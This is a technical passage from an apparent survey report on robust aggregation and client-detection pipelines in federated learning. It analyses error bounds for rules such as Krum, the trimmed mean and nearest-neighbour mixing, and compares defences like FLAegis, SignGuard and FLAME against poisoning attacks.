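|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.14 to 6.56 | 0.50 to 2.62 |
| 10 | 1.50 to 7.77 | 1.33 to 4.43 |
| 15 | 2.18 to 10.20 | 3.00 to 7.79 |
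| 20 | 4.00 to 17.49 | 2.00 to 17.26 |

MultiKrum has the smaller upper bound in every row, but the difference almost vanishes at 20 attackers. The lower bound in that last row is the general one for all rules, because the MultiKrum construction needs N > 3(N − H). Since the ranges overlap in every row, the proofs do not establish that MultiKrum is more robust than Krum, and the evidence for that is so far experimental. The upper bound is also loose when there are no attackers. It equals 1 in that case, but MultiKrum then takes the plain average of honest updates and makes no error.

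With 5 malicious updates, the trimmed mean's coefficient is at most 0.84 and Krum's is at least 1.14, so the trimmed mean has the better worst case.

Bareilles and colleagues find that, when attackers are few, MultiKrum's upper bound improves on Krum's only once m, the number of updates it averages, exceeds about 17% of the clients. Their lower-bound example for m = H, where H is the number of honest clients, also shows how the rule can fail. If 5 honest clients with rare data send −1, 40 other honest clients send 0, and 5 attackers send +0.99, MultiKrum drops the five −1 updates because they are the most isolated. It keeps the attackers' updates, which are slightly less extreme.

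### Averaging before aggregating

Krum and the medians can fail when honest updates disagree, so a server can reduce the disagreement before it applies the rule. Bucketing, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed, shuffles the updates at random, divides them into groups of s, and passes only the group averages to the rule. In the example of 24 against 24, most random pairs either average to 0 or are offset by an opposite pair, so the median of the pair averages is almost certain to be 0.

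Bucketing averages updates in groups of s, which makes the expected squared distance between two honest groups' averages s times smaller than between two honest clients' updates. But one attacker can corrupt a whole group, so the malicious share may also become s times larger. With 5 attackers among 50 updates, pairing leaves 25 groups, up to 5 of them corrupted. The median's coefficient rises from 5.06 to 7.11 but multiplies roughly half the variance, so the bound improves from 5.06V to about 3.6V. With 10 attackers, up to 10 of the 25 groups are corrupted, and the bound worsens from 7.1V to about 18V (own arithmetic). Bucketing therefore helps most when there are few attackers.

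Allouah and colleagues object that bucketing reduces the variance only on average over the random shuffles. An unlucky shuffle can group similar updates together, which leaves the group averages as far apart as the original updates, and attackers can damage the model in those rounds. Their alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, is deterministic. The server replaces each update with the average of its H nearest updates, including itself, and then applies the robust rule to the N averages.

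On the seven numbers with attackers at −1,000, every honest client's five nearest updates are the honest ones, so all five honest mixtures equal 4 and the median moves from 2 to 4, the correct answer. If the attackers send 0 instead, their updates are close enough to get into honest mixtures. The honest client that sent 10 ends up at 4, and the average of the honest mixtures falls from 4 to about 2. Mixing brings the honest updates closer together, but it can also move their average away from the correct answer (own arithmetic).

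The theorem covers both effects. If a rule has coefficient κ, then with mixing its coefficient is at most

8 × (N − H)/H × (κ + 1).

With mixing, the bound approaches zero as the malicious share does, which Krum and the medians cannot achieve alone. For Krum with a single attacker among 50, mixing lowers the bound from 6.1 to 1.2. At larger shares, it does not improve the bound. With 5 attackers the bound for Krum is 6.9, slightly worse than 6.75 without mixing, and with 10 it is 18 instead of 8. For the trimmed mean, the bound with mixing is always weaker (own arithmetic).

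In tests, mixing helped far more than one would expect from these numbers. Allouah and colleagues trained a digit classifier under five attacks, with 17 clients whose data differed greatly, 4 of them malicious. The table gives each combination's lowest accuracy across the attacks. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98.0%.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
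| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

These are the best accuracies reached during training, so the final model could be less accurate. Mixing also did not always help. Against the "A Little Is Enough" attack, the geometric median reached 92.0% alone and 81.3% with mixing. But the trimmed mean improved from 27.5% to 79.0% with mixing, even though its proven coefficient rose from 3.9 to 11.9 (own arithmetic). Allouah and colleagues suspect that an average-case analysis would explain the gain. Until someone provides one, κ is a poor guide to which combination will train the best model.

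Mixing takes extra computation because the server must compare every pair of updates, as it already does for Krum. The server also needs to know H.

### Spectral filtering

The honest variance V adds up the variation in all directions, so a bound of κV can be generous when honest updates differ in many small ways. Spectral filtering looks for the single direction in which the updates vary most. Suppose a share ε of the updates is malicious, and their average lies at a distance D from the honest average. The plain average of everyone is then off by εD. Attackers who are that far away also spread the updates out along the line between the two averages, and the variance along it is at least ε(1 − ε)D². Combining the two gives

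squared error ≤ ε/(1 − ε) × variance along that line.

If 10% of the updates are malicious, the squared error is at most a ninth of that variance (own arithmetic). So if the updates do not vary much in any direction, their plain average is safe, even if some malicious updates remain.

The filter works towards that condition by repeatedly removing the updates that lie furthest out along the direction of greatest variance. A gentler version reduces their weight in the average instead. If 45 honest updates have a variance of 1 along some direction and 5 attackers are 10 away from the honest mean, the total variance is 9.9, of which the honest updates account for 0.9 (own arithmetic). The attackers lie furthest out, so they lose influence first. Once the variance is down to what honest updates could produce, removing more would exclude as many honest clients as attackers, so the filter should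 stop.

The guarantee for RandEigen, the filter by Lee and colleagues, bounds the error by the honest updates' largest variance in any one direction instead of by V. Forty-five updates can differ in at most 44 independent directions, so this variance is between V/44 and V (own arithmetic). The advantage over a κV bound is large when honest differences are spread evenly over many directions, and disappears when most of the variance comes from one group of clients with unusual data.

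Running time has been another obstacle. Karimireddy and colleagues considered earlier spectral methods infeasible for large models because the number of operations grows with the square of the number of weights, reaching 10¹² for a million weights. Lee and colleagues designed RandEigen to avoid this quadratic growth.

### Rules without a finite coefficient

The second stage of FLAegis is an aggregation rule based on the Fourier transform. For each weight, the server estimates the density of the clients' values, using the transform to smooth the estimate, and adopts the value where the density is highest. The idea is that honest clients who roughly agree will form the highest peak, and scattered attackers and outliers will not move it.

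Allouah and colleagues, Bareilles and colleagues, and Xu, Fan and colleagues derive no coefficient for this rule, and it cannot have one if the amount of smoothing is fixed. If both attackers in the seven-number example send −1,000 and the smoothing window is 0.5 wide, every honest value stands alone, so the two identical malicious values form the densest point and the rule returns −1,000. A window 3.5 wide takes in 1, 2, 3 and 4 and gives a result near 2.5. But that window would also fail if the honest values were further apart, and the attackers can choose any number, so no finite κ covers every case (own arithmetic). Smoothing that adjusts to the data avoids the problem in this example but would still need its own proof.

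A rule without a finite coefficient can still be useful. Centered clipping starts from a guess of the honest average, shortens every update's difference from that guess to at most a fixed length τ, and averages the results. Xu, Fan and colleagues show that it has no finite coefficient. If all honest clients send 0 and the attackers send τ/2, nothing gets shortened and the result moves away from 0, although the honest variance is zero. Yet centered clipping was the best robust rule in both tests by Karimireddy and colleagues, with 98.8% accuracy on varied data without attackers and 91.5% when five clients copied another. It limits the attackers' influence in absolute terms. With 50 clients, each can move the result by at most τ/50 in one step, so ten attackers can move it by at most τ/5 (own arithmetic). The server has to choose τ well, because a small τ also weakens honest updates and a large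 one lets attackers move the result further.

The Fourier-based rule with a narrow window has no such absolute limit. In a pipeline, it depends on the detector removing enough attackers that the rest cannot form the highest peak.

### What the bound leaves out

A finite κ does not mean that the model eventually becomes as good as it would have been without the attack. If honest clients each send one exact gradient per round, Allouah and colleagues prove that after T rounds the server can return a model with

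‖gradient of the honest loss‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4LΔ/T.

G² is an upper limit on the honest variance, L measures how quickly the gradient can change, and Δ is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. More rounds shrink the second term but not the first. For the trimmed mean, the first term is 10.7G² with 40 honest updates out of 50 and 144G² with 30 (own arithmetic). No training method can guarantee an error below a quarter of (N − H)/(2H − N) × G². With 40 honest updates, that minimum is 128 times smaller than the trimmed mean's bound (own arithmetic), so the theory gives only a wide range for the error attackers can cause.

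If all honest clients have identical data, G is zero and any finite κ is enough. On non-IID data, G is not zero, and the server cannot measure it without knowing which clients are honest. In practice, clients also compute their gradients on small random samples, and the sampling noise increases the variance among honest clients' gradients even when their data is identical. Allouah and colleagues show that clients can average this noise away over many rounds by sending a running average of their gradients, but the differences between their datasets remain. Federated Averaging departs further from the theorem's setting because its clients take many training steps before they report. The bound on a single aggregation still applies to their updates, but the convergence result does not automatically carry over.

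Backdoors are a more serious gap, because κ limits how far the result moves but not what the movement does. In a model with a million weights, each with a variance of 1 across honest updates, Krum's coefficient permits a total squared error of 6.75 million when 45 of 50 updates are honest. Spread evenly, that is an error of 2.6 per weight, but the bound also permits a shift of 26 in each of 10,000 weights and none in the others. The trimmed mean's bound applies to each weight separately, so it limits the error in every weight to 0.92 (own arithmetic). Even that allows a small push in the same direction in every round. Honest clients' training counters changes that hurt ordinary accuracy, but they have no examples with the attacker's trigger, so little in their training would undo a backdoor.

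Karimireddy and colleagues say their analysis covers only overall accuracy and describe backdoors as an open problem. Attacks on median-of-means, a close relative of bucketing followed by a median, have shown that a good bound on the average is not enough to stop backdoors.

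## How detection errors change the aggregator's task

A robust aggregator that follows a detector receives fewer updates than the clients sent. The detector has removed some honest updates, and attackers may account for a smaller or larger share of the remaining updates than before. The harm depends on the aggregation rule and on how the pipeline connects the two stages.

### How three pipelines join the stages

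FLAegis has the simplest handover from detection to aggregation, because the server applies the Fourier-based rule to the accepted clients' weights unchanged. Mármol Campos and colleagues chose not to rescale the weights because normalising them can slow training. An attacker that the detector misses can therefore send weights of any size.

SignGuard accepts only updates that pass both its length filter and its sign filter, which lowers the miss rate but raises the false-exclusion rate. If each filter independently missed 30% of attackers and excluded 10% of honest clients, together they would miss 9% and exclude 19% (own arithmetic). The server then shortens the longer accepted updates to the median length and averages all the accepted updates. Xu and colleagues note that another robust rule, such as the trimmed mean, could replace this clipped average.

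*FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) is a pipeline designed to defend against backdoors. The server computes the cosine distance between every pair of clients' models and passes the distances to HDBSCAN, a clustering method that groups points by density and leaves isolated ones out. A cluster must contain at least n/2 + 1 clients, so only one can form, and the server excludes every client outside it. It then shortens any accepted update that is longer than the median, averages the results, and adds random noise to every weight of the new model. This is the order in the paper's algorithm and in Fenaux and colleagues' description, although some accounts differ and the paper's introduction mentions the noise first.

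Nguyen and colleagues chose this clustering because detectors that always split clients into two groups and drop the smaller one discard honest clients when nobody is attacking. Attackers can also plant several different backdoors at once, and if there are at least as many backdoors as clusters, one is likely to end up in the honest group. FLAME can treat each attacker as a separate outlier.

However, requiring the accepted cluster to contain a majority of clients does not ensure that most of its members are honest. With 50 clients, the cluster needs at least 26 members, which could be 20 attackers and 6 honest clients, or 77% attackers. Attackers are certain to be a minority of the cluster only if there are 12 or fewer of them (own arithmetic). FLAegis has the same problem, since the larger of its two groups may also contain all the attackers and only a few honest clients.

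FLAME and SignGuard both take the median length of all n updates, including those they exclude. FLAME explains that this keeps the median within the range of honest lengths even if the filter has removed honest clients. In the example where the filter accepts 20 attackers and 6 honest clients, a median over the accepted updates would let the attackers choose the limit. The median over all 50 updates cannot exceed the longest honest one, because 30 of the 50 are honest.

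FLAME's noise comes from differential privacy, a framework that limits how much any one data record can change the output. If S is the median length, each weight receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation

σ = S × (1/ε) × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)),

where smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger protection. Nguyen and colleagues argue that enough noise makes the model free of backdoors, and that filtering and clipping first reduce the amount needed. Their formal proof covers linear models, and for neural networks they rely on experiments. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ is 4.8 times S. Across a million weights, the noise would be about 4,800 times as long as the median update (own arithmetic), so a large model can stay usable only with far weaker noise than that.

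### The share of attackers among accepted clients

A detector with miss rate q and false-exclusion rate p passes on fq malicious updates and h(1 − p) honest ones, so

residual malicious fraction = fq / (fq + h(1 − p)).

If 20 of 50 clients are malicious and the detector excludes 20% of the honest ones (p = 0.2), the aggregator receives 24 honest updates. The FLAegis detector excluded about that share of honest clients when there was no attack. The malicious share, initially 40%, falls to 7.7% if the detector misses 2 attackers (q = 0.1) but rises to 45.5% if it misses all 20 (q = 1) (own arithmetic).

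The detector multiplies the number of attackers per honest client by q/(1 − p). The malicious share therefore rises whenever q exceeds 1 − p, that is, whenever the detector accepts a larger fraction of attackers than of honest clients. In the example, this happens when it misses more than 16 of the 20 attackers.

If the detector misses every attacker, each honest client it excludes increases the attackers' share. With 20 attackers among 50 clients, excluding a third of the 30 honest clients leaves 20 honest clients and 20 attackers, the point at which every rule with a finite coefficient breaks down. With 10 attackers among 50 clients, the detector would have to exclude three quarters of the honest clients to reach that point (own arithmetic). Some attacks are designed to get honest clients excluded.

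When 10 of 50 clients reversed their updates, SignGuard accepted on average 3.9 malicious updates and 27.5 honest ones, so the malicious share fell from 20% to 12%. The variant that also uses cosine similarity reduced it to 3% (own calculation from rates reported by Xu and colleagues).

The figures for FLAegis are harder to interpret because they combine both kinds of error. One of its hardest cases was the min-max attack, in which attackers send an update as far from the average as they can without its distance from the other updates making it stand out. With 5 attackers among 50 clients, the detector classified 73% of clients correctly, which means about 14 errors. Filtering could have cut the malicious share from 10% to zero, if the detector caught all five attackers, or raised it to 12%, if it missed them all (own arithmetic).

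### An error bound for the whole pipeline

Two errors can move the result away from the average of all honest updates. The aggregator may miss the average of the accepted honest updates, and that average may differ from the average of all honest updates because the detector excluded some of them. The residual fraction does not measure how large the combined error can be. The bound below is derived here rather than taken from a source.

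For the first error, let κ′ be the robustness coefficient for the accepted set, as defined by Allouah and colleagues. The squared distance between the result and the accepted honest average is then at most κ′ times the variance of the accepted honest updates. Their definition covers any set of updates, so this bound still applies after a detector has selected updates by their values, whereas a guarantee that assumed random, independent updates might not. The variance of the accepted honest updates can be larger than V, for instance if the detector excludes honest clients close to the average, but it cannot exceed V/(1 − p). It would reach that limit if the remaining share 1 − p accounted for all the squared distance.

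For the second error, suppose the excluded honest updates have an average at distance a from the overall honest average. The accepted ones must balance them, so their average lies at distance pa/(1 − p) on the other side. This gap between the two groups alone contributes pa²/(1 − p) to the honest variance, and that contribution cannot exceed V. The second error is therefore at most √(pV/(1 − p)). Adding the two gives

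error ≤ √(κ′V/(1 − p)) + √(pV/(1 − p)).

The next table applies the bound to the trimmed mean, using the coefficient given by Xu, Fan and colleagues and assuming the server knows exactly how many attackers remain. As before, 20 of the 50 clients are attackers and p = 0.2. With two missed attackers, κ′ = 6 × 24 × 2/22², or about 0.6.

| Attackers missed | Residual malicious fraction | Bound on the error |
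|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.5√V |
| 2 | 7.7% | 1.4√V |
| 10 | 29.4% | 3.5√V |
| 16 | 40.0% | 7.2√V |
| 20 | 45.5% | 15.5√V |
| No detector | 40.0% | 6.0√V |

All of these figures were calculated for this report, and the last column gives worst-case limits, not observed damage. In this setting, a detector that works well tightens the bound by a factor of four, and one that attackers evade completely loosens it by a factor of 2.6. With 16 missed attackers, the malicious share is the same as without a detector, but the bound is higher because false exclusions add their own error and may raise the variance.

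The second term can be reached exactly. In the earlier example of seven honest updates of +1 and two of +4, excluding the two moves the honest average from 5/3 to 1. This shift of 2/3 matches the formula for p = 2/9 and V = 14/9. But the seven accepted updates are then identical, so their variance is zero and so is the first term. The two terms cannot both be at their maximum, and accounting for this gives the tighter bound √((κ′ + p)V/(1 − p)). This lowers the bound for two missed attackers from 1.4√V to 1.0√V but barely changes the one for full evasion, which becomes 15.0√V (own arithmetic).

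The damage from false exclusions depends on which honest clients the detector excludes. Excluding 6 of the 30 at random would typically shift the honest average by only 0.09√V, but excluding the worst possible 6 could shift it by up to 0.5√V (own arithmetic). On non-IID data, a detector that looks for outliers is likely to cause a larger shift than random exclusion, since the clients it excludes may hold the same kind of rare data and pull the average in the same direction.

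Xu and colleagues analyse a related loss, the data that the attackers' clients would have contributed if they had been honest. If every client's true gradient is within D of the overall gradient, losing a share β of the clients shifts the average by at most βD/(1 − β), ignoring sampling noise. The same algebra applies when a detector excludes honest clients, so losing a fifth of them shifts the honest average by at most D/4.

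When there are few attackers, false exclusions can matter more than the attack. With a single attacker among 50 clients, the trimmed mean without a detector has an error of at most 0.36√V. Adding a detector that catches this attacker but also excludes a fifth of the honest clients raises this bound to 0.5√V (own arithmetic). An operator who expects only a few per cent of clients to be malicious therefore needs a detector with a very low false-exclusion rate.

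The bound does not apply to the three pipelines as designed, because the Fourier-based rule in FLAegis has no finite coefficient, and SignGuard and FLAME average clipped updates. Clipped averages have a simpler limit. If r is the residual malicious fraction and no accepted update is longer than S, the missed attackers can shift the average by at most 2rS, before any noise. Suppose all honest updates are identical and of length S, and the missed attackers send the exact opposite. The model then moves 85% of the honest step at r = 7.7%, and 9% at r = 45.5%. In the case where FLAME accepts 20 attackers and 6 honest clients, the model moves backwards by about half a step (own arithmetic).

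This limit grows steadily with r and has no breakdown point, so a clipped average is more robust when the detector fails badly. However, S does not shrink when honest clients agree. If their updates are nearly identical, V and the trimmed mean's bound are both close to zero, while attackers can still shift a clipped average by a large part of a step. Clipping also shortens some honest updates, which moves the result further from the true honest average.

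### Setting the aggregator when the number of missed attackers is unknown

To use the trimmed mean or Krum, a server must set how many attackers to allow for, but after running a detector it does not know how many are left. Mármol Campos and colleagues point out that the number of attackers is hard to know even before filtering.

If the server estimates how many attackers remain by subtracting the number of excluded clients from the number of attackers expected in the round, the estimate is too low by the number of honest clients excluded. In the running example with two missed attackers, the detector excludes 18 attackers and 6 honest clients. Subtracting these 24 from 20 gives −4, so the server would allow for no remaining attackers. If the detector misses all 20 attackers, it excludes only the 6 honest clients, and the server allows for 14 attackers (own arithmetic).

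*Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) analyses what happens when the server's estimate of the number of attackers is wrong. Its results hold for any set of updates, including one that a detector has filtered, although the paper does not consider detectors. Let t be the number of attackers that the server sets the aggregation rule to withstand.

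If t is too low, the error may have no limit. Chen, Zhang and Huang prove that for every t there is a rule that withstands t attackers but has no finite coefficient against any larger number. They give the trimmed mean as an example. Suppose 24 honest clients send 0, two missed attackers send 1,000,000, and the server trims only one value at each end. One attacker's value remains among the 24 that are averaged, so the result is about 41,667. Trimming two values at each end gives 0 (own arithmetic).

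If t is too high, the rule still works but is less accurate than it could be. With H honest updates in the set, its coefficient cannot be lower than

t/(H − t),

however few attackers there actually are. To see why, suppose the server accepts 26 clients and sets t = 12. If 14 of them send 0 and 12 send 1, the 12 could all be attackers, in which case the honest clients agree perfectly and the rule has to return 0. But if the only attackers are two of the clients sending 0, then the honest average is 0.5 and the honest variance 0.25. The squared error is also 0.25, so the coefficient is at least 1, as the formula gives for H = 24. With t = 2, the true number, the limit is 0.09 (own arithmetic).

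Chen, Zhang and Huang show that Krum preceded by nearest-neighbour mixing comes within a factor of 84 of this limit, so the limit correctly describes how the aggregator's error grows with t, though not necessarily its size. They find that the trained model's error depends on t in the same way. They advise never underestimating the number of attackers and overestimating it as little as possible.

Catching attackers does not by itself improve the best possible guarantee, because t/(H − t) does not depend on how many attackers are actually present. Suppose an operator is confident only that at most 10 of 50 clients are malicious, and all 10 are present. Without a detector, the safe setting is t = 10, and the coefficient cannot be lower than 10/30, or 0.33. Now add a detector that catches 9 of the 10 attackers but also excludes a fifth of the 40 honest clients. Unless the operator has grounds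 to lower t, the lower limit on the coefficient rises to 10/22, or 0.45. With t = 1 it would be 0.03 (own arithmetic). Lowering t safely requires a reliable upper limit on the number of attackers the detector misses, and none of the detectors described earlier has a useful one.

In the running example with 20 attackers, the server cannot keep the original setting if the detector passes on 26 updates, because it would have to discard 20 values at each end, or 40 in total.

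Knowing the miss rate would help, but the number of missed attackers varies from round to round. If the detector has an independent 10% chance of missing each of 20 attackers, it misses two per round on average, but three or more in about a third of rounds. To underestimate that number less than once in a thousand rounds, the server has to set t = 7 (own arithmetic). The real number probably varies more, since attackers who send similar updates tend to be caught or missed together.

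Medians avoid the problem because they have no such setting. They withstand any minority of malicious updates among those they receive, so the number of attackers they allow for falls automatically as the detector removes clients. For both medians, the pipeline bound is 6.0√V without a detector, 2.9√V with two missed attackers and 13.9√V with all 20 missed. The trimmed mean has a better bound for two missed attackers, 1.4√V, but only if the server knows there are two. With the cautious setting of t = 7, its proven bound is 3.1√V, slightly worse than the medians' (own arithmetic).

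The second stages of FLAegis, SignGuard and FLAME also work without knowing the number of attackers. Xu and colleagues regard this as an important advantage of SignGuard. When they compared it with rules that do need the number, they gave those rules the true share of malicious clients, a choice they called "somewhat unrealistic". The trimmed mean and Krum perform at their best in tests of this kind.

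## What pipelines achieve against attacks that do not adapt

To show what each stage of a pipeline contributes, a test has to compare the detector followed by plain averaging, the robust rule alone, and the two together. FLAegis (Mármol Campos et al.) compares all three, but few other papers do. In the tests covered here, attackers use published attacks without redesigning them to beat the whole pipeline.

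### The six attacks in the FLAegis tests

Label flipping is the simplest of the six attacks. A malicious client relabels its examples, such as by marking every 3 as an 8, and then trains normally. In the other five, the malicious clients cooperate and write their updates directly. For LIE, described earlier, they estimate the mean and standard deviation from the updates they get by training honestly, then add a small multiple of the standard deviation to the mean instead of subtracting it.

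In the STATOPT attack, the attackers replace each weight in their average model with +γ or −γ, keeping its sign but setting its size to a γ they choose. Mármol Campos and colleagues describe this as a push in the opposite direction, although the two minus signs in their formula cancel out. Either way, normal training would not produce weights that are all the same size, which may be why FLAegis caught every STATOPT attacker.

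Min-max attackers move as far from the honest average as they can without standing out. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, write it as

malicious update = honest average + γp,

where p is a direction the attackers choose. They pick the largest γ that keeps the malicious update's greatest distance from any honest update within the greatest distance between two honest updates. With the honest values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 from the earlier example, that limit is 9, so they can send anything from 1 to 10. Real updates have many weights. If honest updates all lie about equally far from their average, each in an independent direction, attackers can go just as far (own arithmetic). The honest deviations cancel out in the average, but the attackers' deviations all point the same way and add up.

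Min-sum limits the total distance to the other updates instead of the greatest distance. In the same example, the client that sent 10 has a total distance of 30 from the other four, and attackers who keep to that limit can send −2 (own arithmetic). Attackers in the FLAegis tests cannot see honest updates, so for both attacks they estimate them from their own honest training.

The mimic attack, in which all the attackers copy the update of one unusual honest client, requires more knowledge than the FLAegis threat model allows, because the attackers have to see that update.

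### The mimic attack on FLAegis

The experiment used FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters divided by writer. Fifty clients trained a small image-recognition network for 50 rounds, with one pass over their own data per round. Mármol Campos and colleagues made 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the clients malicious and drew new attackers from the same 50 clients every round. With no attackers and no defence, plain averaging reached 84.5% accuracy.

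The second stage made the largest difference under the mimic attack. The table shows the share of clients the detector classified correctly and the model's accuracy with each way of combining the accepted clients' weights.

| Malicious clients | Correctly classified | Detector + plain average | Detector + Fourier-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81.2% | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| 10% | 94.2% | 77.5% | 83.6% |
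| 20% | 86.8% | 72.6% | 83.5% |
| 30% | 83.2% | 65.4% | 83.0% |
| 40% | 82.2% | 59.2% | 81.5% |

When 40% of clients were malicious, the robust rule raised accuracy by 22 points after the detector had already removed many of the attackers. Even if all the detector's errors were missed attackers, attackers made up on average at most 6% of the accepted clients when 10% of all clients were malicious, and at most 23% when 40% were (own arithmetic).

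Plain averaging lost a surprising 24 points to copies of one honest client. In the tests by Karimireddy and colleagues described earlier, it still reached 92.7% on handwritten digits when 5 of 25 clients were copying another. One possible explanation is that the FLAegis detector failed badly in some rounds and hardly at all in others, which an average detection rate would hide. Until someone repeats the test, the 22-point gain is better treated as an example of how much a second stage can matter than as a typical result.

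The Fourier-based rule also did better than one might expect. It picks the most common value for each weight, so attackers who send exact copies have a good chance of creating a false peak. Presumably the honest values were close enough together on most weights to outnumber the copies.

SAX, the detector's first step, caused part of the problem that the second stage solved, because it makes the copies harder to recognize. Without SAX, the pipeline reached 84.1% accuracy with 10% malicious clients and 83.3% with 40%, both higher than with the full pipeline. Removing SAX would help an operator who expected only mimic attacks, but under min-max with 40% malicious clients, removing it lowered accuracy from 82.5% to 77.5%.

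### The other attacks and the cost of a second stage

Under the other five attacks, the robust rule helped only when the detector made many mistakes, which happened for min-max and min-sum when 10% of clients were malicious.

| Attack | 10% malicious: plain average | 10% malicious: robust rule | 40% malicious: plain average | 40% malicious: robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 80.9% | 83.3% | 83.9% | 82.5% |
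| Min-sum | 80.5% | 83.3% | 84.1% | 83.3% |
| LIE | 83.9% | 83.8% | 84.3% | 83.8% |
| STATOPT | 83.8% | 83.5% | 84.8% | 83.7% |
| Label flipping | 83.8% | 83.4% | 84.9% | 83.9% |

All these figures include the detector. It classified 73% of clients correctly under both min-max and min-sum when 10% were malicious, and at least 95% at higher shares. Accepting every client would have been correct for 90% in the 10% setting (own arithmetic), so by this measure the detector did worse than no detector. Mármol Campos and colleagues suggest that a few attackers placed close to honest clients do not form a cluster dense enough to find. The attack may also have been milder at 10%, because the greatest distance between any two of 5 clients is usually smaller than between any two of 20. Attackers who estimate the limit from their own updates then have to stay closer to the average.

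The detector made no errors under LIE, STATOPT and label flipping at any malicious share from 10% to 40%. In these cases, using the robust rule instead of plain averaging lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on average. With no attackers, the difference was 0.5 points (own arithmetic for both). Both differences are small compared with the losses under the mimic attack.

Mármol Campos and colleagues report a single accuracy for each setting, with no repeated runs or error margins, so such small gaps could be due to chance. Their results without attackers allow a rough check, because they are listed separately for each of the six attacks even though the six experiments are the same when there are no attackers. In these experiments, the full pipeline scored between 83.2% and 83.6%, and the detector with plain averaging between 83.6% and 84.4%. Chance therefore seems to account for less than a point,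 so the gains of two to three points under min-max and min-sum are probably real. The half-point loss is probably real too, because plain averaging scored higher in 17 of the 18 comparisons in which the detector was perfect or there were no attackers (own arithmetic). But all these runs used the same 50 clients, so they do not show how much the results would change with others.

The detector's false exclusions had no visible effect on overall accuracy. With no attackers, it wrongly excluded about a fifth of the clients, yet accuracy with plain averaging was 84.0% on average. When it correctly excluded 5 attackers and kept all 45 honest clients, accuracy was 83.8% (own arithmetic). The false exclusions could still have harmed recognition of rare characters, which would barely change the overall figure.

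Mármol Campos and colleagues hope to improve the detector until they can drop the second stage, which would simplify the pipeline and recover the lost accuracy. Dropping it would be reasonable if detection becomes reliable against attacks nobody has tested yet. Their results give reason for caution, because a detector that was perfect against three attacks let through enough mimics to ruin a plain average.

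The experiment covers one dataset, one small network and only attacks on general accuracy. The attackers do not know the aggregation rule, so they do not try to exploit it. Drawing new attackers in every round also helps the defence by letting the model learn from everyone's data, since a client that is malicious in one round is usually honest in a later one. If the same 20 clients attacked throughout, the model would never learn from their honest data.

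### The robust rule alone and behind weaker detectors

Without a detector, the Fourier-based rule fell to about 78% under min-max, min-sum and LIE as the malicious share grew. The full pipeline stayed between 82.5% and 83.8% under these attacks at a 40% malicious share, about five points higher. At that share, the detector with plain averaging did better against all three, at 83.9% to 84.3%. However, Mármol Campos and colleagues found that, of the three designs, only the full pipeline held up against all six attacks.

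They also tested the same aggregation rule after three other detectors, SignGuard, FedDMC and LoMar. All three did better with it than with their original averaging, but their accuracy still declined as the share of malicious clients rose. The rule alone ranked second overall, behind only FLAegis, so adding any of the other three detectors worsened its results.

This can happen when a detector accepts attackers more readily than honest clients. All three detectors classified clients poorly in some of these tests. Under LIE, SignGuard's accuracy fell to about 60% once more than 20% of clients were malicious. Accepting every client would also be 60% accurate when 40% are malicious (own arithmetic). LoMar's accuracy under LIE was between 40% and 60%. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to FedDMC, for the reasons given earlier. Still, an operator cannot assume that placing a detector before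 a robust rule will always help.

### Other tests that separate the stages

Xu and colleagues tested the parts of SignGuard separately on identically distributed photographs. The attacks were random updates, LIE, and a reversed honest update enlarged as far as the length filter allowed, or 100 times when the version under test had no limit on length. No single part handled all the attacks, but grouping clients by sign worked against a wide range of them when combined with either the length filter or clipping. Clipping complements detection because, although it can't identify a reversed update, it prevents one that detection misses from counting 100 times.

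*FedSecure* (Alkazaz, 2026) reports all three comparisons for a system that detects attacks on networks of connected devices. In each round, the server picks 10 of 100 clients, clusters their updates and excludes outliers. It then gives more weight to accepted updates that point in nearly the same direction as the group's geometric median. The results below are for clients with very different data and are given as F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks found.

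| Version | No malicious clients | 30% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Detector only | 0.761 | 0.683 |
| Weighting only | 0.848 | 0.512 |
| Both | 0.842 | 0.752 |

The second stage adds 0.069 to the detector's score under attack, but it adds more, 0.081, when there is no attack (own arithmetic). The weighting therefore seems to help by reducing the influence of honest clients with unusual data, and the table provides no evidence that it limits the harm from missed attackers. It also considers only an update's direction, not its length, so it is not a robust rule in the sense used here.

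The numbers are doubtful. Alkazaz states that the results are averages over five runs, but elsewhere leaves a systematic evaluation over several runs to future work. Alkazaz also reports that FedSecure reached a score of 0.80 within 98 rounds under the same conditions as the right-hand column, where its score is 0.752. Krum is reported to have reached 0.80 as well, yet it scored only 0.642 on equally varied data with no attackers.

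*FLIFRA*, by Anley, Genovese and colleagues, combines a filter on the clients with a server that weights clients by reputation. The filter removes unusual training examples before the clients train. The server raises a client's reputation when its update is close to the coordinate-wise median of all updates, and ignores clients whose reputation is too low. On three network traffic datasets, adding the filter raised the F1 score by 1.0 to 1.3 points with 10% malicious clients and by 2.6 to 3.5 points with 40% (own arithmetic). The standard deviations were between 0.6 and 2.0 points, so the gains at 10% are less certain than those at 40%.

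These gains grow with the malicious share, as expected if the first stage removes poison. However, the filter works only if malicious clients run it. Anley and colleagues assume that the attacker fully controls its devices and can send any update, so it could switch the filter off. They did not test the filter with plain averaging, so it is unclear how much the reputation system contributes. On one dataset with 40% malicious clients, WeiDetect, a defence that screens updates using trusted data, slightly outperformed the combination of filter and reputation system.

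Yue and colleagues reverse the usual order of the stages. Their server first applies several existing defences to the full set of updates, each of which produces a candidate model. FreqFed, a detector, then clusters these candidates and averages the largest cluster, so one faulty defence does little harm if most of the others agree. In tests with 30 clients and non-IID data, no existing defence was best against every attack, and each failed badly in at least one case. The combination kept the average loss of accuracy well below 10 points on two image datasets, even when 30% to 50% of clients were malicious.

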